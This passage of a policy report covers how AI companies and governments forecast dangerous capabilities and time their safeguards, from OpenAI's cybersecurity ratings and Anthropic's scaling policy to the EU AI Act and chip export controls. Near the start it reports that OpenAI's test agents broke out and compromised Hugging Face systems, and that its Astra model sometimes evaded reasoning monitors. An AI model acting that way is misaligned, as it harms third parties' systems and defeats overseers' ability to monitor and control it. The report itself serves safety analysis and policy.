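In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not know for a week, according to Fortune (2026). The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, and that the weakness was therefore in its research systems.

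The forecast was roughly right about the capability, but OpenAI's December plan focused on malicious users, and the harm came from agents acting beyond their permission during a test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company monitored internal coding agents and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools.

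OpenAI strengthened these internal controls after the incident. It required stronger isolation for programs that run code written by models, and cut riskier work off from the internet so that one breach should not be enough to reach it. It also added a monitoring system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to automated systems for closer investigation. If those systems report a likely serious breach, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

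| Date | Safeguards in place | Still missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025, High in biology | Refusal training, two-stage filter, account bans | Vetted access for biologists |
| 5 February 2026, High in cybersecurity | Refusal training, automated monitoring, pilot of vetted access | Monitoring of all internal work with tools, stronger isolation |
| 7 August 2026, Critical not ruled out | Monitoring of all agent work with the new model, Astra | Isolation for much of that work, which OpenAI paused |
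| 1 September 2026, Critical | Stronger isolation and refusals, monitoring that can stop a task | Security upgrades for some small experimental runs, still on hold |

A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for Astra. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day and paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

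On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. The model had used previously unknown flaws to break out of a well-defended browser and take full control of an operating system. OpenAI released the model two days later, initially limiting its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

The table of warnings lists 25 days for this case, which overstates the warning OpenAI had. The Critical threshold requires safeguards during development, so the warning period ends when the capability first exists inside the company. By 7 August, Astra existed and OpenAI was already working with it, so the company had no warning and had to pause work to make up for the missing preparation. It could pause quickly, but catching up was slow. It had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it restarted its largest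 training run only on 28 August. Many other tasks were still waiting for a secure environment on 18 August.

Less than seven months passed between the first High rating in cybersecurity and the first Critical one. OpenAI's biology safeguards took more than a year to develop. If the safeguards for Critical take as long, a company that starts work on them when a model reaches High will finish about five months late.

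A safeguard can become less effective as models improve, even if the models behave more safely in tests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to get round its cybersecurity rules, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra never attacked the surrounding systems in a simulation of the July test, whereas Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to in 56 per cent of runs. But the company's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to. A developer that plans to rely on monitoring written reasoning therefore also needs to forecast how long it will keep working.

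### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's forecast from February 2025 was easier to check because it specified the model and gave a rough likelihood. The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet said there was a "substantial probability" that the company's next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, which was also the basis for OpenAI's ratings. Anthropic had not established that the model could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

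Anthropic had first described ASL-3 in September 2023, 20 months before it turned on the safeguards. Preparation took at most that long, since the company did not work on everything from the start. Some parts were clearly under way before the February forecast. Early that month, Anthropic had published research on classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, and let outsiders spend thousands of hours trying to defeat a prototype. The classifiers became the main protection against misuse of Opus 4.

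The other half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights with over 100 security controls. These include requiring two people to approve some actions and limiting outgoing data to slow theft. If the weights fill a terabyte and only a gigabyte can leave each hour, copying them takes about six weeks, which gives the security team time to notice.

Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it took effect. The revised standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have lasting access to the systems that handle model weights or can request further access. Few companies could stop such a person, so the change may have made the standard more realistic. But it also made the deadline easier to meet, and outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic made the change mainly for realism or to meet the deadline.

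### From a promise to pause to dated goals

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Any such delay now depends partly on whether the company has a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the old commitments, it publishes a safety roadmap with target dates and regular reports on the risks from its models. It describes the roadmap's targets as public goals that it will grade itself against.

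Unlike an if-then commitment, a dated goal lets staff start work before anyone declares a model dangerous. But the date doesn't move when AI progress speeds up. Suppose Anthropic plans a security upgrade for 12 months from now and expects its models' time horizon to double every four months. The upgrade will then have to protect a model with eight times today's horizon. If the doubling time falls to two months, the company could finish the upgrade on schedule but need to protect a model with 64 times today's horizon. A roadmap therefore needs to state the growth rate it assumes and include a rule for bringing dates forward if growth is faster.

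In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

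### The dispute over acceleration

Six months later, METR's second objection became the main issue. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that "dramatically" accelerates AI research. Its October 2024 policy defined this as making two years of progress in one, measured at the average rate from 2018 to 2024. The company put that at roughly a thousandfold annual increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. By November 2026, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That month Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in a post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

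The answer depends on what counts as acceleration. METR estimates 1.9 for the total growth in Anthropic's scores, with two well within the margin of error. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's own contribution is about 1.7. Both figures use a baseline that starts in March 2024. Progress was probably slower in the earlier years that the 2024 policy used, so the same growth would be a larger multiple of that pace, but part of the difference would come from advances unrelated to AI doing research. METR's result also can't settle whether Anthropic met the 2024 definition, because it measures index points rather than effective compute.

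Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much". In the statement that Chan and Huamani reprinted, he did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy and what new security measures it planned. McCandlish, who is responsible for applying the policy, also defended the redactions to METR's report.

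The February rewrite was partly meant to make it easier for Anthropic to declare a threshold crossed, but METR's staff still took a public position before Anthropic did on whether it had been crossed. Anthropic may have needed more time because the measurements are difficult. But a threshold this hard to apply is a poor trigger for security work that needs years of preparation.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

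Google DeepMind's method is closest to the early triggers described above. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", and the company tests whether its models are approaching them. Each early-warning test has an alert threshold, set low enough to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In the first version of the framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training on an existing model.

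An alert threshold set this way allows for a delay in noticing, but not for the time needed to build safeguards. If the critical level is a time horizon of 100 hours and the doubling time is four months, an alert that only has to cover the three months until the next test can be set at 59 hours. If it also has to cover 12 months of building safeguards, it should be set at about seven hours. A 59-hour threshold gives Google DeepMind enough time only if most of the work on safeguards is complete when the alert goes off.

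Google DeepMind's first cybersecurity alert came in the spring of 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for the critical level at which a model would significantly help attackers. The company thought that revisions over the next few months might reach that level, so it sped up work on safeguards. In November it reported that a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, had still not reached any critical level. The alert therefore gave at least six months' warning, more than any forecast in the table of warnings, and the company had time to prepare without holding back a release. A lower alert threshold gives more warning, but it also produces more alerts that no model follows by reaching the critical level soon afterwards.

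The third version of the framework, from September 2025, kept the alert thresholds and extended safety reviews to the large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. After the Hugging Face incident, this looks sensible, because a company that runs its reviews only before a public release may have already been using the dangerous model internally for months.

### Protecting weights from states

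Protection against theft by a foreign state has the longest lead time of all the safeguards in these frameworks. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
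| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those states |

The early steps are mostly managerial. A company can keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer employees access to them and hire outsiders to attack its systems. Going beyond SL3 requires changes to hardware and buildings. The weights have to stay encrypted even while chips use them, which requires specially designed chips. At SL5, the networks that hold weights are completely isolated, and physical limits restrict how much data can leave. Nevo and colleagues concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would need years of development and help from national security agencies.

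A developer chooses the site and the chips for a data centre long before it trains a model there, and replacing them later means taking expensive computers out of use. Researchers who are used to copying a model freely also need new tools before they can work in an isolated network. OpenAI expects AI to do most security work soon, which could shorten the software work, but AI won't do the construction or the background checks.

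Suppose a company needs 24 months to reach SL4 and publishes a forecast five months before a model crosses the threshold, as in the table of warnings. To reach SL4 by the time the model crosses, it must have started work 19 months before the forecast. The problem is most acute for automated AI research. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended SL2 for most of its critical levels but SL4 for models that could automate AI research. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, a 24-month project that began in November 2026 would finish at least ten months late.

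Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company. Developers stop short of security that could withstand such programmes partly because it slows their researchers, while a rival without it loses nothing until somebody steals its model. Google DeepMind has argued that the benefit of this security to society also depends on other developers adopting similar protection. A spy who cannot get the best model from one company can try another, so a government that wants SL4 across the industry will probably have to require it or help pay for it.

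### Who checks the forecast

A developer has an advantage as a forecaster because it has inside access and can decide quickly. OpenAI runs its risk tests while a model is still in training. In August 2026, it issued a public notice and began a partial pause within a day of reaching an internal conclusion, when an outside tester might still have been waiting for access.

Commercial interests can bias a developer's forecast either way. A company that expects expensive safeguards or a delayed release has a reason to rate its model low, but warning that the next model will be dangerously capable is also good publicity. The precautionary ratings suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic acted before they had proof, although in each case the safeguards were close enough to ready that the rating did not stop the launch. A harder test is how a developer behaves when it expects its model to cross a threshold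 and has no safeguards ready. Astra came closest to that situation, and OpenAI did delay its work, though the Hugging Face incident had already made inaction embarrassing.

Outside reviewers can correct for bias only if they can publish what they find. METR's agreement let Anthropic redact anything in the report. According to Mowshowitz, METR was free to disclose only what kind of access it had, that there were redactions, and whether its conclusions depended on them. These disclosures are enough to warn readers that evidence is missing, but readers cannot use them to make their own forecast.

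A developer can also change the rule it will judge itself by. When OpenAI published its February 2025 forecast, its framework barred further development of any model that still scored Critical after safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI replaced those scores with a rating of the model's capability and a separate judgement about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Astra might have passed under either version, because its safeguards could have lowered the old score. But the new version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly discloses that it is doing so.

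Even small differences in wording make a forecast harder to score. In December 2025, OpenAI described High capability in cybersecurity as the ability to break into well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The February rating instead used the framework's definition, which is about removing obstacles to large-scale attacks, so a model could meet one definition without meeting the other.

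Developers could make their forecasts easier to check with little extra work. In June 2025, OpenAI could have published a forecast that a model had, say, a 70 per cent chance of passing a named set of tests by the end of September. It could have fixed the tests and pass marks that same day and asked the UK AI Security Institute to run the tests. After a few years of such forecasts, officials would know how often the company's 70 per cent forecasts came true and how many months' warning they usually gave before a model reached a threshold.

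## AI laws and chip export controls that took effect years later

Legislators rarely publish a capability forecast with a bill, but they rely on one when they decide which systems to regulate, where to set a threshold and when the duties begin. If that forecast is wrong, the law stays as written until they amend it, whereas a developer that misjudges its next model can change its plans within weeks.

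The table shows how long some recent measures took from the final decision to the start of the duties.

| Measure | Final decision | Applies from | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | May 2024 | August 2025 | 14 |
| EU AI Act, first high-risk duties | May 2024 | December 2027 | 42 |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 |
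| Illinois's SB 315, outside audits | July 2026 | 2028 | At least 17 |
| US chip export rule | October 2022 | October 2022 | Less than 1 |
| US "diffusion" rule on chips and models | January 2025 | Withdrawn May 2025 | Never applied |

### The EU AI Act before and after ChatGPT

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by their use. It wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and to put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. This approach assumed that the maker of an AI system could say in advance what the system was for. The proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models, which can draft a contract, write a program or tutor a child. OpenAI had released one such model, GPT-3, ten months earlier, but the Commission underestimated how much these models would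 matter.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on a final text that December. The Act came into force in August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. By METR's original estimates, GPT-3 had a time horizon of about nine seconds, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the duties began, had a time horizon of more than two hours.

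The high-risk duties have taken even longer. They were due in August 2026, but the technical standards for how companies should comply were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026), the earlier of which is about 79 months after the Commission proposed the law. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) see the Omnibus as a sign that the EU is already wavering on its aim of "future-proof" regulation, which they attribute to geopolitical competition.

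If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows sixteenfold during the 16-month postponement alone. But duties on high-risk uses become outdated more slowly than rules about model capabilities. For example, a rejected job applicant has much the same interest in a fair decision whichever model made it.

### A threshold of 10^25 operations

The negotiators chose computing power to separate the most advanced general-purpose models from the rest. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Developers of these models have to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

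A common estimate of training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens are the words or fragments of words it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23. Outside estimates for GPT-4, the best public model when the negotiators chose their number, were around 2 × 10^25. The threshold therefore described the best models of 2023, with no allowance for growth before the duties began.

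*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the Act's recitals also count the computing power used for fine-tuning after the main training run and for generating synthetic training data. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required American developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, did not specify how to treat fine-tuning. Neither threshold covers the computing power a model uses while it answers questions. This gap grew in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better the longer it works on a problem.

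In July 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one model available in the EU had officially been reported above the EU threshold, and researchers estimated that a few others were. By April 2025, about 30 models were above it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval from 103 to 306.

Kumar and Manning first projected the total computing power used for AI. One estimate put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, while the past growth of training compute suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, for a weighted average of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of this computing power would go to training models for release, and divided that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They say the weights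 are subjective. Their database also leaves out many less notable models, so the true count may be higher. But some of the models they count will never be sold in the EU, and others may not be general-purpose models as the Act defines them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the threshold is fixed while the training compute of the most advanced models doubles about every six months. At that rate, training compute grew tenfold in the 20 months between the political agreement and the start of the duties. To separate the best models from the rest as it did in December 2023, the threshold would have had to be 10^26 by August 2025, the figure in a proposal the paper cites, and about 4 × 10^26 by August 2026, when enforcement began. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would therefore not solve the problem for long. Kumar and Manning expect 81 models above that level by the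 end of 2028, compared with two in April 2025.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but the Act has no formula that updates it automatically. Parliament and the member states have three months to object to a change, and can ask for three more. If officials spend a year studying and drafting a change and nobody asks for an extension, training compute will have grown almost sixfold by the time the change applies.

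A relative threshold would not need these amendments. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Because rivals keep the size of their training runs secret, a developer might not know whether its model was covered. A regulator that received this information could publish the current threshold every few months.

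A relative threshold fits the Act's definition of systemic risk, which concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but it is poorly suited to a danger that begins at a fixed level of capability. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* cites an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP to train in December 2023 would have taken about 1.6 × 10^24 in August 2025. A law meant to catch every model able to help someone make a weapon should therefore have a threshold that falls over time.

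For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, performed about as well as the leading American chat models. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only after someone notices it.

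### A legal duty to forecast

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, each company divides a risk into tiers and describes the safeguards each tier would need. It must also give "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimates may be ranges or probability distributions, and companies must justify them, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

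This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor ask of forecasters, except that the main reader is a regulator. Companies must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, which contains the estimates, within five business days of confirming it. They must also reassess the framework at least every 12 months, taking into account how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months. That period is shorter than the 24 months assumed earlier for securing model weights against state attackers. Companies are not required to include how long each safeguard would take to build, so the AI Office could learn that a company expects a dangerous model in ten months but not that its safeguards would take 18 months to build.

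METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets a tier for hacking at the point where a model succeeds half the time on problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. A company that adopted the framework would have to reach security level SL3, enough to stop most criminals, before developing such a model. To do so, it would have to forecast when a model would reach the tier and start the security work early enough. The document is a template, so it does not show what any company has done.

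There is little public evidence of how well companies carry out the forecasting duty. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it had published a compliance framework for California's law and other rules, but the announcement does not mention timeline estimates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. They cover risk management as a whole, so a company could score badly and still forecast well, but they show that many frameworks left important things vague shortly before enforcement began.

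Companies and officials were still discussing forecasting methods in March 2026. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of companies that had signed the code considered combining their estimates into an industry-wide view. This could protect commercial secrets, but a typical date would mislead a government that needs to know when a capability first exists. If five companies expect to reach a tier in 6, 14, 16, 18 and 20 months, the median is 16 months, but one company expects to get there in 6. Similarly, if each of five companies has an independent 20 per cent chance of reaching the tier within a year, the chance that at least one does is 67 per cent. The AI Office should therefore publish the chance that at least one company will reach a tier by a given date, calculated from the companies' separate estimates.

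The taskforce's July meeting covered, among other topics, the clauses that let a company go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released an unsafe one, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The AI Office wanted companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

### California, New York and Illinois

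California passed a law more quickly, but only on its second attempt. The first bill, SB 1047, was introduced in February 2024 and would have required yearly outside audits from January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because he thought regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a less strict successor, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced.

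SB 53 applies to models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Companies needed only three months' notice because most of the large ones already had such frameworks. Anthropic supported the law and argued that it would stop companies from quietly abandoning these practices. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, though, and the company rewrote it within two months of the law taking effect.

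In SB 53, the legislature set fixed thresholds for compute and revenue but let each company decide what its framework requires. The compute threshold of 10^26 operations will cover more and more models, as Kumar and Manning's forecast shows, but the revenue threshold should keep the number of companies with the heaviest duties fairly small. The revenue threshold also exempts a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply from those duties. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

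New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office to oversee them. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. It takes effect in January 2027. The delay between signing and taking effect is nine months longer than California's, which gives the state time to set up the office, though the reporting duty needs far less preparation.

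Illinois's SB 315 most resembles the audit law imagined earlier. The governor signed it in July 2026, and audits start in 2028. If the time horizon doubles every four months, models in January 2028 will be able to complete tasks about 19 times as long as they could at the signing. If it doubles every seven months, the tasks will be about five times as long. A fixed list of tests would soon be outdated, but audits can keep up with the technology if they check whether a company follows its own current framework and the company keeps that framework updated. Even so, the first Illinois audits will come two years after those that SB 1047 would have required.

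A long delay also gives opponents time to stop a law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. New York and Illinois had to plan for possible court challenges as well as for growth in AI capabilities.

### American controls on chips for China

The American government took the opposite approach with chips, putting restrictions into effect two weeks after announcing them. On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the Department of Commerce announced that selling the most advanced AI chips to China would require a licence. Officials expected that whoever had the most advanced chips would be able to build the best AI, including for military uses, so they did not have to predict chatbots. Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, had said the month before that America should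 keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

That broad forecast has held up well, but the officials guessed wrong about which feature of a chip mattered. The rule covered chips that had high processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. By November, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had a version for China called the A800, which had the processing power of the restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, an equivalent of the newer H100, followed in 2023.

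The department closed this gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping the connection-speed test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less processing power but a large, fast memory. This makes it poor for training models but good for running them. Running models became much more important when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, so the H20 was probably more valuable than the officials had expected. In April 2025, 18 months after the revision, the government required a licence for the H20 as well.

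It reversed this decision in July, and in August it arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales. In December Trump announced he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20 and more than three times the limit in the 2022 rule. In January 2026 the department began to consider H200 applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Chinese officials have at times discouraged their companies from buying either chip. Friedman's warning about policies that tighten and relax at the wrong times applies here, since each change gives buyers a reason to stock up before the next.

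The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 was much more ambitious. It divided countries into three groups, limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy, and controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had 120 days to prepare, but on 13 May, two days before the compliance date, the new administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The preparation time had allowed opponents to defeat the rule before anyone could see its effects.

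### Why the effect on computing power comes later

An export ban stops new purchases, but a country keeps the chips it already has. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that the world's stock of computing power suitable for AI grows 2.25-fold a year. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of computing power, and a ban then applies to one of them. The table compares a perfect ban with one that lets the restricted country keep up for the first year through a gap like the one that allowed A800 sales. The last column assumes the same gap, but after the first year smugglers bring in a fifth as much new computing power each year as the unrestricted country adds.

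| Years after the ban | Unrestricted country | Perfect ban | One-year gap | One-year gap, then smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 225 | 100 | 225 | 225 |
| 2 | 506 | 100 | 225 | 281 |
| 3 | 1,139 | 100 | 225 | 408 |

After three years, the unrestricted country has about eleven times as much computing power as the restricted one under a perfect ban, five times as much with a one-year gap in the ban, and less than three times as much with smuggling. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out failures of old chips and the restricted country's own chip production. But they show that a gap in the first year still matters years later, because the chips bought then stay in use.

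The effect on the best models can come even later. A country that uses a tenth of its training compute on its largest model can raise that share to half, making the training run five times as large without any new chips. Kumar and Manning estimate that training runs for leading models grow four to five times larger each year, so the country could keep up for about another year, though its other projects would have less compute.

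DeepSeek partly fits this pattern. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. V3 and the company's reasoning model R1 caused alarm in Washington around the start of 2025, more than two years after the first rule, partly because of chips the rule had failed to cover.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

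### Whether the controls worked

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure. He argued that they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 to 50 per cent and encouraged China to develop its own chips. Nvidia has an interest in selling to China, but the concern is reasonable, since a ban gives Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought American products. Critics also cite DeepSeek as evidence that Chinese engineers responded to scarce chips by using computing power more efficiently.

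Supporters of the export controls can also cite DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. A developer that trains one strong model on a small cluster may still lack the chips to run many experiments or serve hundreds of millions of users. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023.

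A seven-month gap could mean the controls succeeded or failed, because nobody knows what the gap would have been without them. There is stronger evidence that the controls reduced the computing power available to Chinese companies than that they held back the best Chinese models. Critics who declared the policy a failure in January 2025 were judging it partly by chips sold before the revision. But supporters cannot ask for more time indefinitely. They should say which measure they expect to change and by when, for example the ratio of Chinese to American computing power in 2028.

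### Ways to keep a rule up to date

These measures give officials different ways to correct a mistaken forecast.

| Design | Example | How it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | SB 53's limit of 10^26 operations | The legislature amends the law | Slow, even with yearly recommendations |
| Updatable threshold | The AI Act's 10^25 FLOP | The Commission amends it unless Parliament or the member states object | No deadline or formula |
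| Broad delegated power | US chip controls | The Department of Commerce issues a new rule | Easy to reverse |
| Review date | The AI Act's four-yearly reports | The Commission reports and may propose amendments | Long gaps between reviews |

Governments acted fastest by far when they used powers already delegated to agencies. Congress had given the Department of Commerce its authority over exports in 2018, so the department could issue the chip rule without a new law. Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to restrict ChatGPT four months after its release, more than two years before the AI Act would apply to the model behind it. But existing powers cover only the problems that earlier legislators had in mind, so Italy's order dealt with personal data and children's access and did not address dangerous capabilities.

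The power to update a rule has the same limitation. The Commission's 2021 proposal let officials add new uses to the high-risk list, but only in areas already on it, such as education or policing. Officials could have used this power to cover a new kind of exam software, but not to create duties for general-purpose models, because the drafters had not expected to need that category.

Officials also have to use their power to update the threshold. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter said they had written it for an expected 5 to 15 companies and feared that the threshold would soon cover hundreds of models. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, let companies contest the presumption quickly, and consider thresholds based on capabilities. They also wanted a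 unit to follow technical trends, because at the AI Office "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They suggested reviewing the code itself about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Training compute that doubles every six months grows 16-fold in two years and 256-fold in four, so even on that schedule officials would need a way to change numbers between reviews.

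Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 experts on European policy in two rounds in mid-2024 and found a consensus that the future of AI rules would depend more on how authorities implement them than on their technical detail or scope. Only a few respondents came from industry, and people who work on a law may overestimate how much good administration can improve it. The chip controls only partly support the experts' view, because better enforcement could have reduced smuggling but would not have stopped legal sales of the A800.

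### Did the EU act too early or too late?

The Centre for Future Generations argues that the EU's AI Act came too slowly and may also be premature. The Act took over three years to pass while the technology advanced, and it will be hard to amend. It could also commit institutions to a path that does not fit how AI develops, and it leaves out subjects such as defence and labour market disruption.

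The case that the EU acted too early is strongest for the high-risk duties. Legislators set a start date before anyone had written the standards, then had to postpone it. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 spent money sooner than necessary, while those that had waited lost nothing, which gives companies a reason to delay preparing for the next deadline. The threshold is another example, since negotiators chose it 20 months before it would apply and included no rule for adjusting it.

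The EU's rules for general-purpose models came late. The duties began 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could not enforce them until 44 months after it. An earlier start would probably not have helped much by itself, because the Commission did not expect these models to become so important, as its 2021 proposal shows. A forecast that gave them even a modest chance of becoming so could have justified including a duty to provide information, which would have been a small burden if the models had remained unimportant.

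Starting in 2021 still saved time, because Parliament and the member states already had a bill to amend when ChatGPT appeared. If the Commission had instead proposed its first AI law in April 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and that law had taken as long as the real one, the duties for general-purpose models would have begun in the summer of 2027 instead of 2025. Most of the Act's lead time went on agreeing definitions, institutions and penalties, and much of that work was still useful after the forecast behind it had failed. But negotiators could have left the compute threshold blank until shortly before the duties began and then set it using the models of 2025.

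## What governments did after AI forecasts were published

The forecasts behind the AI Act and the chip controls were mostly unstated, so outsiders could not check them or press officials to act on them. Since 2023, AI company leaders and researchers have published forecasts with specific dates, and some have presented theirs directly to legislators. Such a forecast probably led a government to act sooner if an official document or a decision-maker cites it, or if the timing is otherwise hard to explain. Both signs can mislead. Officials sometimes cite a forecast to justify a decision they have already made, and a minister may act on one without mentioning it.

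### Amodei's warning about biological weapons

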